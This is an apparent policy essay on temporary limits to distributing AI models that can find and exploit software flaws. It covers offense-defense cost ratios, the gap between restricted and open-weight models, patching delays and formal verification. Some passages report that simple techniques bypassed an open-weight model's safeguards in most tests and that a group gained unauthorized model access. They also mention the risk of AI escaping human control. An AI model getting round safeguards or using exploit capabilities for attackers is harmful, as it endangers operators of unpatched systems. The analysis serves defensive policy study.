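# Temporary attacker advantage and time limits on restricting access to AI models

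## The argument for temporary limits on AI access

Some AI models can find security flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. This ability helps both the people who repair software and the people who break into it, so a developer or government may impose a distribution limit, a rule or decision that keeps such a model, or some of its capabilities, from general use. Supporters of temporary limits argue that the restriction need last only through the offense window, the period in which a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They want each limit to end on a set date or at a defensive milestone, a measurable level of defense, partly to answer critics who think such limits give too much power to a few companies and governments.

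The idea drew wide attention in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at attacking software, and gave it only to selected defenders through a program named Project Glasswing. In the accompanying technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) predicted that such models would eventually help defenders more than attackers, but warned that attackers could gain in the short term if developers released the models carelessly.

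### One flaw, from discovery to installed patch

One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that organizations use to run firewalls. In 1998 its developers added a feature that lets a computer report to a sender which pieces of a transmission have arrived. The code contained an error that allowed an attacker to crash the machine remotely. Nobody noticed the error for 27 years, until Mythos Preview detected it in a batch of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total. The maintainers then wrote a patch.

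A patch protects a machine only once its operator installs it. Publishing a patch may even help attackers, who can study the change to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could turn known but not yet widely patched flaws into working attacks. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* puts the usual lag between a patch's release and its installation at weeks to months. Industrial equipment is patched even more slowly. In a 2024 survey cited in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, only 15% of organizations applied patches monthly or more often, and nearly half of respondents blamed a shortage of staff or expertise.

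### What "offense-dominant" means

The claim that a capability helps attackers more than defenders is a claim about the offense-defense balance. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed this concept in the 1970s to explain when states feel threatened by each other. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, describe it informally as the relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks. They add that the balance is defined only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. A criminal who wants to crash a hospital's firewall and an intelligence service that wants to read a ministry's mail face different balances, even if both use the same model.

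The usual measure is a ratio of costs. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe generalized this to other kinds of attack. Let A be what the attacker invests, D what the defender invests, and F(A, D) the success the attacker can then expect. For a chosen level of success s, their measure is

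R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = s}

that is, the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that achieves s. A larger R means an easier attack. Suppose a company spends $1 million on defense and an intruder needs $2 million to get in: R is 0.5. If a new model lets the intruder succeed for $250,000 while the company's budget stays put, R rises to 4. The formula also makes clear that R may vary with D, so a single number for "the" balance can mislead.

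Attacker advantage can be defined in terms other than cost. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) lists several, including the extent of damage, a target's exposure to coercion, and difficulty or inconvenience. For temporary limits, speed matters at least as much. An attacker with a capable model might exploit a flaw within hours of its discovery, while the owners of the affected machines take weeks to install the patch. But a capability can give attackers a speed advantage without raising expected damage by much, since attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security.

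Van Evera, writing about war between states, used "offense-dominant" to mean that offense is easier than usual, though perhaps still harder than defense. Lohn likewise thinks it more useful to ask how AI shifts the balance than to ask which side is ahead. On that reading, an offense window opens when a new capability shifts the balance toward attackers, regardless of which side had the advantage before. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) point out in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that one system can favor offense in one domain and defense in another, so a window applies to a particular capability and use, and seldom to a whole model.

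### The kinds of distribution limit

The strictest limit is to withhold a model from everyone outside the company that made it. Attackers then can't use the model unless they steal it, but defenders can't use it either, and they benefit only from the flaws the company finds and reports.

Vetted access limits the model to approved users, usually defenders. Project Glasswing began this way, with eleven named partners besides Anthropic and over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Someone has to run the vetting, and organizations that fail it or never apply have weaker tools.

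Under hosted access with safeguards, the public can use the model on the developer's servers while filters refuse or divert dangerous requests, so only some of the model's capabilities are restricted. A developer can combine this with vetting. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes Fable 5.2, which is generally available, and Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organizations can use, as the same underlying model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar plan to release the Astra model generally but reserve advanced cybersecurity work at first for a small group of testers. Filters can miss dangerous requests and block legitimate ones. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, and OpenAI expected its safeguards to obstruct some legitimate work.

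Under government licensing, a developer needs official permission to supply a model, either to anyone or to certain customers. The United States came close to this in June 2026, when it placed export controls on two Anthropic models. The Next Web called the controls the first such measure aimed at specific AI models rather than at chips.

The remaining limit is a refusal to release open weights, the model parameters that anyone can download and run. A developer can tighten a filter it has loosened or remove users it has approved, but it cannot recall weights it has released. A temporary refusal leaves it free to release them later. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026 in favor of open models, concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories still oppose a prohibition, partly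 because defenders also need capable models and partly because customers fear depending on a single provider.

### The power objection and the time-limited reply

Restricting access to a model gives power to those who have it and to whoever decides who else gets it. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Letting the government decide moves this power without dispersing it. By July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). In September, Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that the White House had not published its framework for reviewing models and that only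 big companies had read it. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes the fullest case against this concentration of power, and also objects that keeping people out diverts money and attention from patching.

The argument for temporary limits accepts that whoever keeps access gains power, but tries to limit that gain. Its best-known source is the policy researcher Helen Toner's essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which argues against a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious actors indefinitely. Toner observes that once a developer has reached a given level of capability, the cost of matching it falls fast, often within a couple of years from that of a world-class computing cluster to that of a high-end gaming chip. Enforcing a permanent ban would therefore mean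 monitoring more and more people and smaller and smaller machines, and the ban would become less effective over time. She prefers to treat the period between a capability's first appearance in a restricted model and its availability to attackers as an "adaptation buffer", and to use it to improve security practices, build new defensive tools and plan for recovery. She accepts limited efforts to lengthen this period.

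The head start Toner describes ends when attackers get the capability, but a limit on distribution can stay in force long after attackers have got the capability another way. It then burdens only the people who obey it, which is why there are demands for an explicit end. Even the Stimson Center accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind, so much of the disagreement is about whether such limits can be kept temporary.

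### The six premises

Set out in full, the argument needs six claims:

1. A new capability at first helps attackers more than defenders.
2. That advantage shrinks as defenses mature.
3. A distribution limit delays attackers more than it delays defenders.
4. People can observe when the offense window opens and when it closes.
5. Whoever imposed the limit will in fact lift it when the window closes.
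6. The advantages that the limit confers in the meantime do not persist.

Premises 1 to 3 justify having a limit at all. The reply to the power objection depends on premises 4 to 6, all of which a person could reject while still accepting the case for restricting a model.

If a capability helps defenders from the start, limiting access only keeps a useful tool from them. This is plausible, and it can be true of one model but not the next. A month before Mythos Preview, Anthropic had judged its Opus 4.6 model far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues compared the two models on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a rerun of the experiment. This is strong evidence of new attacking skill, but it does not measure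 how much defenders gained from the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published two months before Mythos Preview, left open whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more and noted that the answer depends partly on choices about access.

If the attackers' advantage is instead real but permanent, there is never a safe date to lift the limit. The argument then becomes one for permanent control, and the power objection applies in full. There is some reason to expect the advantage to shrink in software. Once every operator has installed the OpenBSD patch, an attack that relied on the flaw no longer works. Carlini and colleagues also point to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. In biology, the advantage may last longer. In a July 2026 statement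 of Anthropic's position on open weights, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that capable models could help people weaponize viruses quickly, while defense would take years even in the best case. Better models may not close such a gap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein predictor that still cannot easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

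The claim that a limit delays attackers more than defenders fails if attackers can readily get an equivalent capability through a rival model, theft or independent development. In that case, the limit only delays defenders. Just Security reported that at least one group had gained unauthorized access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, and that Chinese companies had repeatedly matched American models within months. When the June export controls hit Anthropic's own products, the company protested that the capability in question was widely available from other models, according to The Next Web. How much defenders lose depends on whose software they run. The owner of an OpenBSD firewall needs only the patch, not Mythos itself. A hospital with software written in-house has no outside maintainer to send a patch, so without access to the model it must look for the flaws with weaker tools.

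If nobody can observe when the window of attacker advantage closes, any expiry date for a limit on access is a guess, and in practice the judgment falls to whoever holds the model and knows most about it. In the OpenBSD case, Anthropic knew about the discovery and the patch is public, but no single party can inspect all the affected machines to see whether the patch has been installed. Timing the end of a limit is harder still because it depends on the measure used, since a window might have closed in terms of expected damage but still be open in terms of speed.

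A temporary limit becomes permanent in practice if nobody lifts it. The usual way to prevent this is a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date or event unless someone renews it. But a company restricting access has reasons to want renewal, since selective access, as Axios observed, lets AI companies sell their most powerful models while appearing careful with them. The wording of the condition for lifting the limit also matters. In April Anthropic tied wider release of Mythos-class models to progress on its own safeguards, a condition that a company can meet without any more machines being secured. A company can also lift the limit on a model but keep the limit on the capability, which is roughly the case with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

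Finally, a temporary limit may end on time and still leave its beneficiaries ahead. Lock-in is a market or political advantage that outlasts the limit, and an expiry date does not undo it. The OpenBSD patch gives no one a lasting advantage, because anyone can install it. But a security vendor could keep its lead if it spent the restricted months building products on the model and signing customers its rivals could not serve. Just Security predicted that organizations would move in large numbers to cloud services run by a few trusted companies with early access. Those customers would have little reason to move back after the model's general release.

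## The defenders' head start and the attackers' advantage are different periods

The defenders' head start and the offense window are consecutive periods that people debating temporary limits often confuse. The head start begins when a capability first appears in a restricted model and ends when attackers can use the same capability. The offense window begins then and ends once defenders have their defenses in place. A distribution limit lengthens the head start, but it shortens the offense window only if defenders use the extra time to prepare.

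In a hypothetical case, a developer finds on January 1 that its new model can break into a common type of hospital server. Defenders need eight months to find the flaws, write patches and get hospitals to install them. If the developer releases the model to everyone on February 1, attackers and defenders start work on the same day. If it gives the model only to defenders that day, attackers must wait for a substitute, meaning another way to get an equivalent capability. They get one on July 1, when a rival publishes a similar model with open weights.

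| Case | Head start | Offense window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General release on February 1 | January 1 to February 1 (1 month) | February 1 to October 1 (8 months) |
| Limit; defenders start work on February 1 | January 1 to July 1 (6 months) | July 1 to October 1 (3 months) |
| Limit; defenders start work on July 1 | January 1 to July 1 (6 months) | July 1 to March 1 (8 months) |

If the defensive work takes T months and defenders complete u months of it during the head start, the window lasts T − u months, or zero once u reaches T. An extra month of head start therefore shortens the window by at most a month, and doesn't shorten it at all if defenders spend that month waiting. In the last row, the limit postponed the attacks by five months but left hospitals exposed for just as long as they would have been without it.

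In the middle row, the limit serves no purpose after July 1, although hospitals remain exposed until October. If defenders had finished before July, the limit would have lost its purpose sooner, because a general release would no longer have created a period of attacker advantage. Real cases are more complicated because attackers get a capability at different times. An intelligence service might steal a model months before a criminal gang can download an equivalent.

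### Why Toner rejects indefinite nonproliferation

Helen Toner's "adaptation buffer" is close to the head start as defined here, but it can begin earlier, as soon as people can clearly forecast a capability that no model yet has. In her April 2025 essay, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, since OpenAI had described its own models as "on the cusp" of doing so. Society can therefore gain time by forecasting better, which restricts nobody's access, as well as by delaying release.

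Her objection that a permanent ban would need ever wider monitoring applies to policies with a fixed-capability target, such as stopping novices from hacking the power grid. The skill that worries the government stays the same while the most advanced AI keeps improving. The objection doesn't apply to what she calls a frontier target, such as tracking how fast the most advanced AI is progressing, because a government can do that by watching the largest and most expensive computing clusters, which few organizations can build.

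Toner illustrates this with uranium. If the amount of uranium and the degree of enrichment needed for a small nuclear weapon kept dropping, inspectors could start by monitoring large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but Toner thinks AI is doing so. She therefore sees some use for chip export controls in limiting who can build a world-class cluster, but none in stopping someone with eight chips in a basement.

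She acknowledges that adaptation may fail. The buffer may be too short, or operators of critical infrastructure may find it too hard to change their security practices. Someone may also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving defenders little or no warning. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil and a risk of losing control of superintelligent systems, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control.

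### The case for nonproliferation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, worry more about how long defense takes. They point out that many existing viruses still have no cure and that software in critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years or even decades. Some systems cannot stop running for an update, some depend on software whose developer has gone out of business, and some work only with an old version. The paper makes an exception for frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser. It proposes letting technology that favors defense spread widely and restricting technology that favors offense and could cause a catastrophe.

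Hendrycks and colleagues propose three sets of barriers against terrorists and small rogue states. Governments would license sales of high-end AI chips and track where the chips go, perhaps with chips that shut down after crossing an unauthorized border. Developers would protect model weights from outside attackers and their own staff. Public models would refuse or filter dangerous requests, though researchers such as virologists could get fuller access after verification. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect these barriers to stop a superpower from stealing weights, and think that trying to stop one would do more harm than good. But they want an international agreement against publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

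Toner reads this as a plan to block access indefinitely, which is understandable because its main precedents, such as controls on fissile material, have no expiry date. But Hendrycks and colleagues also write that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution to malicious use", and that it gives policymakers time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner's list of defensive measures includes similar steps. However, the chapter on nonproliferation by Hendrycks and colleagues does not specify a date or a defensive milestone at which any of the restrictions would end.

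Other advocates may also want less than they seem to. When Toner presses them, she often finds that they expect AI to progress so fast that nonproliferation would matter only briefly, and that they favor something like delaying open releases of new capabilities by a year or two. She also says many of them worry at least as much about AI takeover as about misuse. Her account is based on private conversations, so we can't tell from it how common the view is. If she is right, the public argument is partly about permanent nonproliferation, which few people want.

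Hendrycks and colleagues think defense takes a long time, and Toner thinks nobody can hold a capability back for long. Both could be right, in which case a head start would help defenders little. If securing a water system takes ten years and attackers get a substitute for the restricted model after six months, even a perfectly used head start shortens the attackers' advantage by only a twentieth.

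### Defending with a better model than the attackers have

Defenders may need less time if they have a stronger model than the attackers. Pilz, Heim and Brown gave an early account of how this could happen in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, drawing heavily on a 2020 paper by Tucker and colleagues about data. Let f(i, t) be the performance that a developer gets at time t by investing i dollars in computing power for training. Better chips and algorithms raise performance for the same money:

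f(i, t + 1) > f(i, t)

This has two consequences. The first is the access effect: more people can reach a given level of performance as its cost falls, which Toner also describes. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The second is the performance effect: a developer that keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. By the time a small company can afford a capability that a leading developer pioneered, the leader usually has a newer model, which it can use to look for software flaws before people with weaker models exploit them.

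A capability can therefore spread to attackers without leaving defenders worse off, but the argument has limits, several of which Pilz, Heim and Brown raise themselves. When performance approaches a ceiling, as it did in handwritten digit recognition in the early 2000s, followers catch up. The leader can still run more copies of its model, but the model is little better than its followers' models. Leading companies may not build defensive tools unless governments pay for them, and the tools may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without a human's approval.

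A dangerous capability might also first appear in a small specialized model. Training the protein predictor AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Many groups could afford to train a model that size, so the first to develop the capability might not be a company willing to restrict access to defenders at first. Toner accepts that frontier models can defend against weaker ones to some extent, but treats this as one part of adaptation.

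### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Once anyone publishes open weights with a given capability, restricting access to the original model can no longer keep that capability from attackers. The head start that restrictions give defenders can therefore last no longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models. It can end sooner if someone steals the model or a rival hosts a similarly capable one with poor safeguards.

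Recent estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general ability mostly fall between two and six months. The research group Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one index and, for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, compared the best open-weight model with the closed models that preceded it. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed one rather than come statistically close. Epoch AI earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

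The lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed by 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released. The 64-day figure is the relevant one for a head start, since attackers could download the model from November 4. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, trailed by 175 days at its release. A United States rule against releasing open weights would not have delayed Kimi.

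These comparisons probably understate the head start that a restricted model gives. Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, and Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public benchmarks. The lag for a particular skill can also differ from the average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly.

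Estimates specific to hacking are more useful here, and they are somewhat longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it is based on fewer tests. AISI's estimates for most of 2025 were six to ten months, so the lag had narrowed.

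The same tests support Toner's point about cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

AISI warned that its July result could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made that spring. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived, pointing to Zhipu's next release, GLM-5.3. Simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

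That would make the head start about five months from the April announcement of Mythos Preview, plus however long Anthropic had the model before then. Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and had itself restricted Mythos Preview. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) gives an independent estimate that is slightly less favorable to GLM-5.3, placing it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

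The lag has not changed much since. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights from November, about five months later.

A head start of around half a year is well short of the year or two that Toner's contacts had in mind. Extending it would require the cooperation of Chinese developers, whose models now determine how long it lasts. Half a year may be ample for a browser that updates itself, but a water plant that has not patched its software for a decade would only have time to begin updating it.

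## Why an attacker's advantage might fade, and where it might not

A half-year head start is most useful if the attackers' advantage that follows it is temporary. For software, the main theoretical reason to expect this is Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of the search for undiscovered flaws, in which extra effort by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

### A program with 100 flaws

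Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it. The probability of this is p(1 − p) for each flaw, so the attacker can expect 100p(1 − p) usable flaws.

| p | Both find | Only the attacker finds | Neither finds |
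| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.95 | 90.25 | 4.75 | 0.25 |

A tool that raises both sides' chance of finding a given flaw from 0.1 to 0.5 nearly triples the attacker's supply of usable flaws, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts that supply by four fifths. When both sides search poorly, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. When both search well, the defender has already repaired most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare the defender to a country building a wall along its border. Invaders can go around a wall that covers only half the border, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much.

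The cost measure R gives the same numbers. The attacker has to find 1/(1 − p) flaws on average to get one usable flaw. If the defender has found 10 flaws, the attacker has to find about 1.1, so R is 10/1.1, or 9. If the defender has found 95, the attacker has to find 20, and R drops to 95/20, or 4.75.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders rarely find the same flaws as attackers, so their searches barely reduce the number of flaws attackers have. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that this is true when little effort goes into searching. In the top row of the table, the defender has repaired only one of the ten flaws the attacker found. Rescorla's argument fails only once defenders search far more thoroughly than they did when he wrote.

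Even 4.75 usable flaws is a lot if an attacker needs only one. At p = 0.95, the attacker has a more than 99% chance of holding at least one, and at p = 0.99 the chance is still about 63%. Some attacks need several flaws at once. Stuxnet, which sabotaged an Iranian nuclear facility, used four in Windows. But defenders generally have to find nearly every flaw to leave a determined attacker with none.

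The example assumes that the number of flaws is finite and nobody adds new ones, that both sides search equally well, that their discoveries are independent, and that a repair takes effect as soon as the defender finds the flaw. If the defender instead has an older tool and finds 10 flaws while the attacker finds 50, the attacker ends up with 45 usable flaws.

If the two sides use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender. Suppose each side finds 50 out of 100 flaws, and the defender also finds 45 of the attacker's 50. The attacker then has 5 usable flaws, compared with about 25 if the searches were independent. Carlini and colleagues pointed each copy of Mythos Preview at a different file, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, which hints at this kind of overlap.

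In the model, small improvements help attackers first only while defenders have found fewer than half the flaws. A large enough leap could skip that period, since going from 0.1 straight to 0.95 would cut the attacker's supply from 9 to about 5. Nobody knows where most programs stand, because nobody has a list of their undiscovered flaws. But Carlini and colleagues found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, even with the weaker Opus 4.6, which suggests that defenders had been nearer the top of the table than the bottom. Even if a leap does take defenders to the bottom row, attackers still have an advantage until the flaws are repaired.

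### Anthropic's forecast and the fuzzers

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues forecast the same pattern without using a formal model. They expect AI models like Mythos Preview to eventually favor defenders, because defenders will direct their resources more efficiently than attackers and fix bugs before new code ships. They think the transition may be rough even if AI companies release models carefully.

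Carlini and colleagues' main precedent for a fading attacker advantage is the fuzzer, a tool that tests software with random inputs. Fuzzers helped attackers before they became a standard defense, and projects such as OSS-Fuzz now devote substantial resources to fuzzing important open-source software. Carlini and colleagues add that most security tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers.

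The comparison is reasonable, but fuzzers were a milder case. A fuzzer finds a crash, and a skilled person then has to work out whether and how to exploit it. Mythos Preview can do both jobs. One of its attacks, which chained several flaws to take full control of a Linux machine, took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Fuzzing also helped defenders partly because somebody paid to run it on other people's code. The precedent therefore supports the forecast best for widely used open-source software and provides little evidence about software such as a hospital's scheduling system. Anthropic sells the models, which gives it an interest in an optimistic long-run view.

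### Proofs that rule out a class of flaws

Defenders cannot be sure of finding every flaw by searching. Formal verification offers more certainty, because a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof that a program can never misbehave in a specified way. For flaws of that kind, p is effectively 1 for the defender, and a better search tool no longer helps the attacker.

Until recently, formally verifying software took experts years, and few projects attempted it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the startup Theorem in which Claude wrote formal proofs for 123 open-source libraries, working from their compiled code. The project also found bugs that everyone had missed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs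 cover 239 of the places where OSS-Fuzz feeds test input into these libraries. A fuzzer tries only a sample of inputs, while the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks for every input under 64 megabytes.

They rule these out only at those entry points and within a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. Most deployed software runs on other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, a processor type that is harder to model but much more widely used. That report came eight days after Anthropic's announcement, so the limitation to RISC-V may not last long.

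Deciding what to prove is a more lasting difficulty. A program proven never to crash can still accept a forged password. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof applies only to its own model and specification, the statement of what the program is supposed to do. They write that AI has made proofs easier to produce, so the bottleneck is now writing specifications and choosing assumptions.

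A post on kirancodes.me, for example, describes a crash in lean-zip, a library for compressed files. Its developers had proved that its compression and decompression were correct, but not the code that reads an archive's header. A 156-byte file whose header listed a size of several exabytes made the program request more memory than the machine had, and crash. The ordinary unzip program handles the same file without trouble. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the technique, but hearing that a system is formally verified doesn't give him much confidence that it is correct.

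Shared components such as the 123 libraries could therefore plausibly all be verified by proof eventually, since one proof benefits every program that uses the component. But proofs cannot stop an employee from giving away a password, and they don't help a company that never installs the verified version.

### Organizations that patch late

In the worked example, a flaw disappears when the defender finds it, but in practice customers still have to install the patch. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that the scaling result therefore applies to firms like Google that invest in defense when the threat grows, but not to most companies. They call the rest "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software and have few security staff. They cite British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within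 two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

If an organization installs a share r of the patches, the formula becomes 100p(1 − rp), which gives the expected number of flaws attackers can use against it.

| Share of patches installed | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 9 | 25 | 4.75 |
| 90% | 9.1 | 27.5 | 13.8 |
| Half | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.9 |
| None | 10 | 50 | 95 |

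An organization that installs half its patches or fewer never reaches the turning point. Whenever search improves on both sides, it becomes less safe, even if other organizations become safer. Such organizations are worse off than the table shows, because the table assumes attackers find all their flaws unaided, when attackers can also work from published patches. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did this without human help, and much faster than the days to weeks per flaw that a skilled researcher used to need.

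Late patching caused enormous damage long before such models existed. In 2017, two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited, the WannaCry malware encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused over $4 billion in losses. That year the credit agency Equifax patched most of its systems within days of a warning but overlooked one old web application. Attackers got in through it two months later and took records on about 148 million Americans. Murphy and Stone recount that, years earlier, an internal audit had recommended automated patching and a complete inventory of systems, but Equifax had done neither.

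Most badly defended companies have escaped serious attacks. Murphy and Stone attribute this to a shortage of skilled attackers, who had more vulnerable targets than they could attack and picked the profitable ones. AI reduces the labor an attack needs, so companies that were not worth attacking may become worth it. This was a forecast in 2025, based more on economic reasoning than on measured attacks, but the low cost of Mythos Preview's exploits fits it well.

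The advantage over these companies could still fade. Companies tend to spend much more on security after a successful attack, as Equifax did, though the attack itself is costly. Customers of large technology firms also get some protection without doing anything, for example when Google secures the servers that host their applications. But many of these customers also run software built in-house, which they have to patch themselves.

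### New code and old hardware

Developers also keep adding new flaws as they write code, and even a cleanup can introduce a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues describe a case in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that nearly every major video service uses. A programming error from 2003 was harmless until 2010, when developers restructured the code around it. Every fuzzer and human reviewer missed the resulting vulnerability for 16 years.

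Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than developers introduce them. AI affects both rates. Murphy and Stone report that Lohn thinks AI will probably give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones, but may also help developers design less vulnerable systems.

Suppose developers add n flaws a month and defenders then find and fix a share p of all the flaws present. The number left after each month's search settles at n(1 − p)/p. With 10 new flaws a month and p = 0.5, that is 10. If AI-written code raises the number of new flaws to 100 a month and p stays the same, it is 100. If p also rises to 0.95, only about 5 remain, fewer than before the increase. Software can therefore become safer even as AI adds more flaws, if searching improves enough. Defenders do better still if they search before release, when attackers usually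 can't get at the code. Nobody has shown whether better searching will outweigh the increase in flaws in practice. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and found no single answer to which side AI would help. Each stronger model may also find flaws that earlier models missed, so defenders would have to search the same code again.

Some machines can't be patched, because their startup code is in permanent memory or the company that made them no longer exists. They stay vulnerable until their owner replaces them. If a utility replaces its controllers every 20 years, at a steady rate, it replaces 2.5% of them during a six-month head start. In the meantime, it can disconnect the rest from the internet or filter the traffic that reaches them, which may be enough for machines that need little contact with the outside world. Carlini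 and colleagues advise owners of critical outdated hardware and software to make contingency plans now.

### Pathogens and missiles

The scaling result is not specific to software. Garfinkel and Dafoe give conditions that are together sufficient for it:

- A defender who fully covers a weak point stops attacks there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every weak point.
- With less investment, some gaps remain for the attacker to exploit.
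- An attack fails overall if it fails at every weak point, and succeeds to some degree if it gets through at any.

Patched software meets these conditions reasonably well. For missiles, the doubtful one is whether a defender can ever cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If the attacker launches A missiles, the defender launches D interceptors and divides them evenly, each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and each surviving missile has a probability Q of hitting the ship, then the expected number of hits is

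Q · A · (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each missile, each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its target, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. A quarter of the missiles get through, so the ship takes an average of 2.5 hits from 10 missiles and 25 from 100. Increasing both arsenals in proportion therefore helps the attacker. To keep the hits from 100 missiles down to about 2.5, the ship would need five or six interceptors per missile, or more than 500 in total, compared with 20 for the original 10 missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that any number of interceptors would form a complete barrier, because they would get in each other's way.

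Cities differ from warships, and intercontinental ballistic missiles fly very differently, but the same arithmetic makes it hard to defend against large numbers of them, and a single nuclear warhead getting through would be a catastrophe. More than six decades after these missiles entered service, no country has a defense that could stop a large attack. If a country had promised in 1960 to restrict missile technology only until defenses caught up, it would still be restricting it today.

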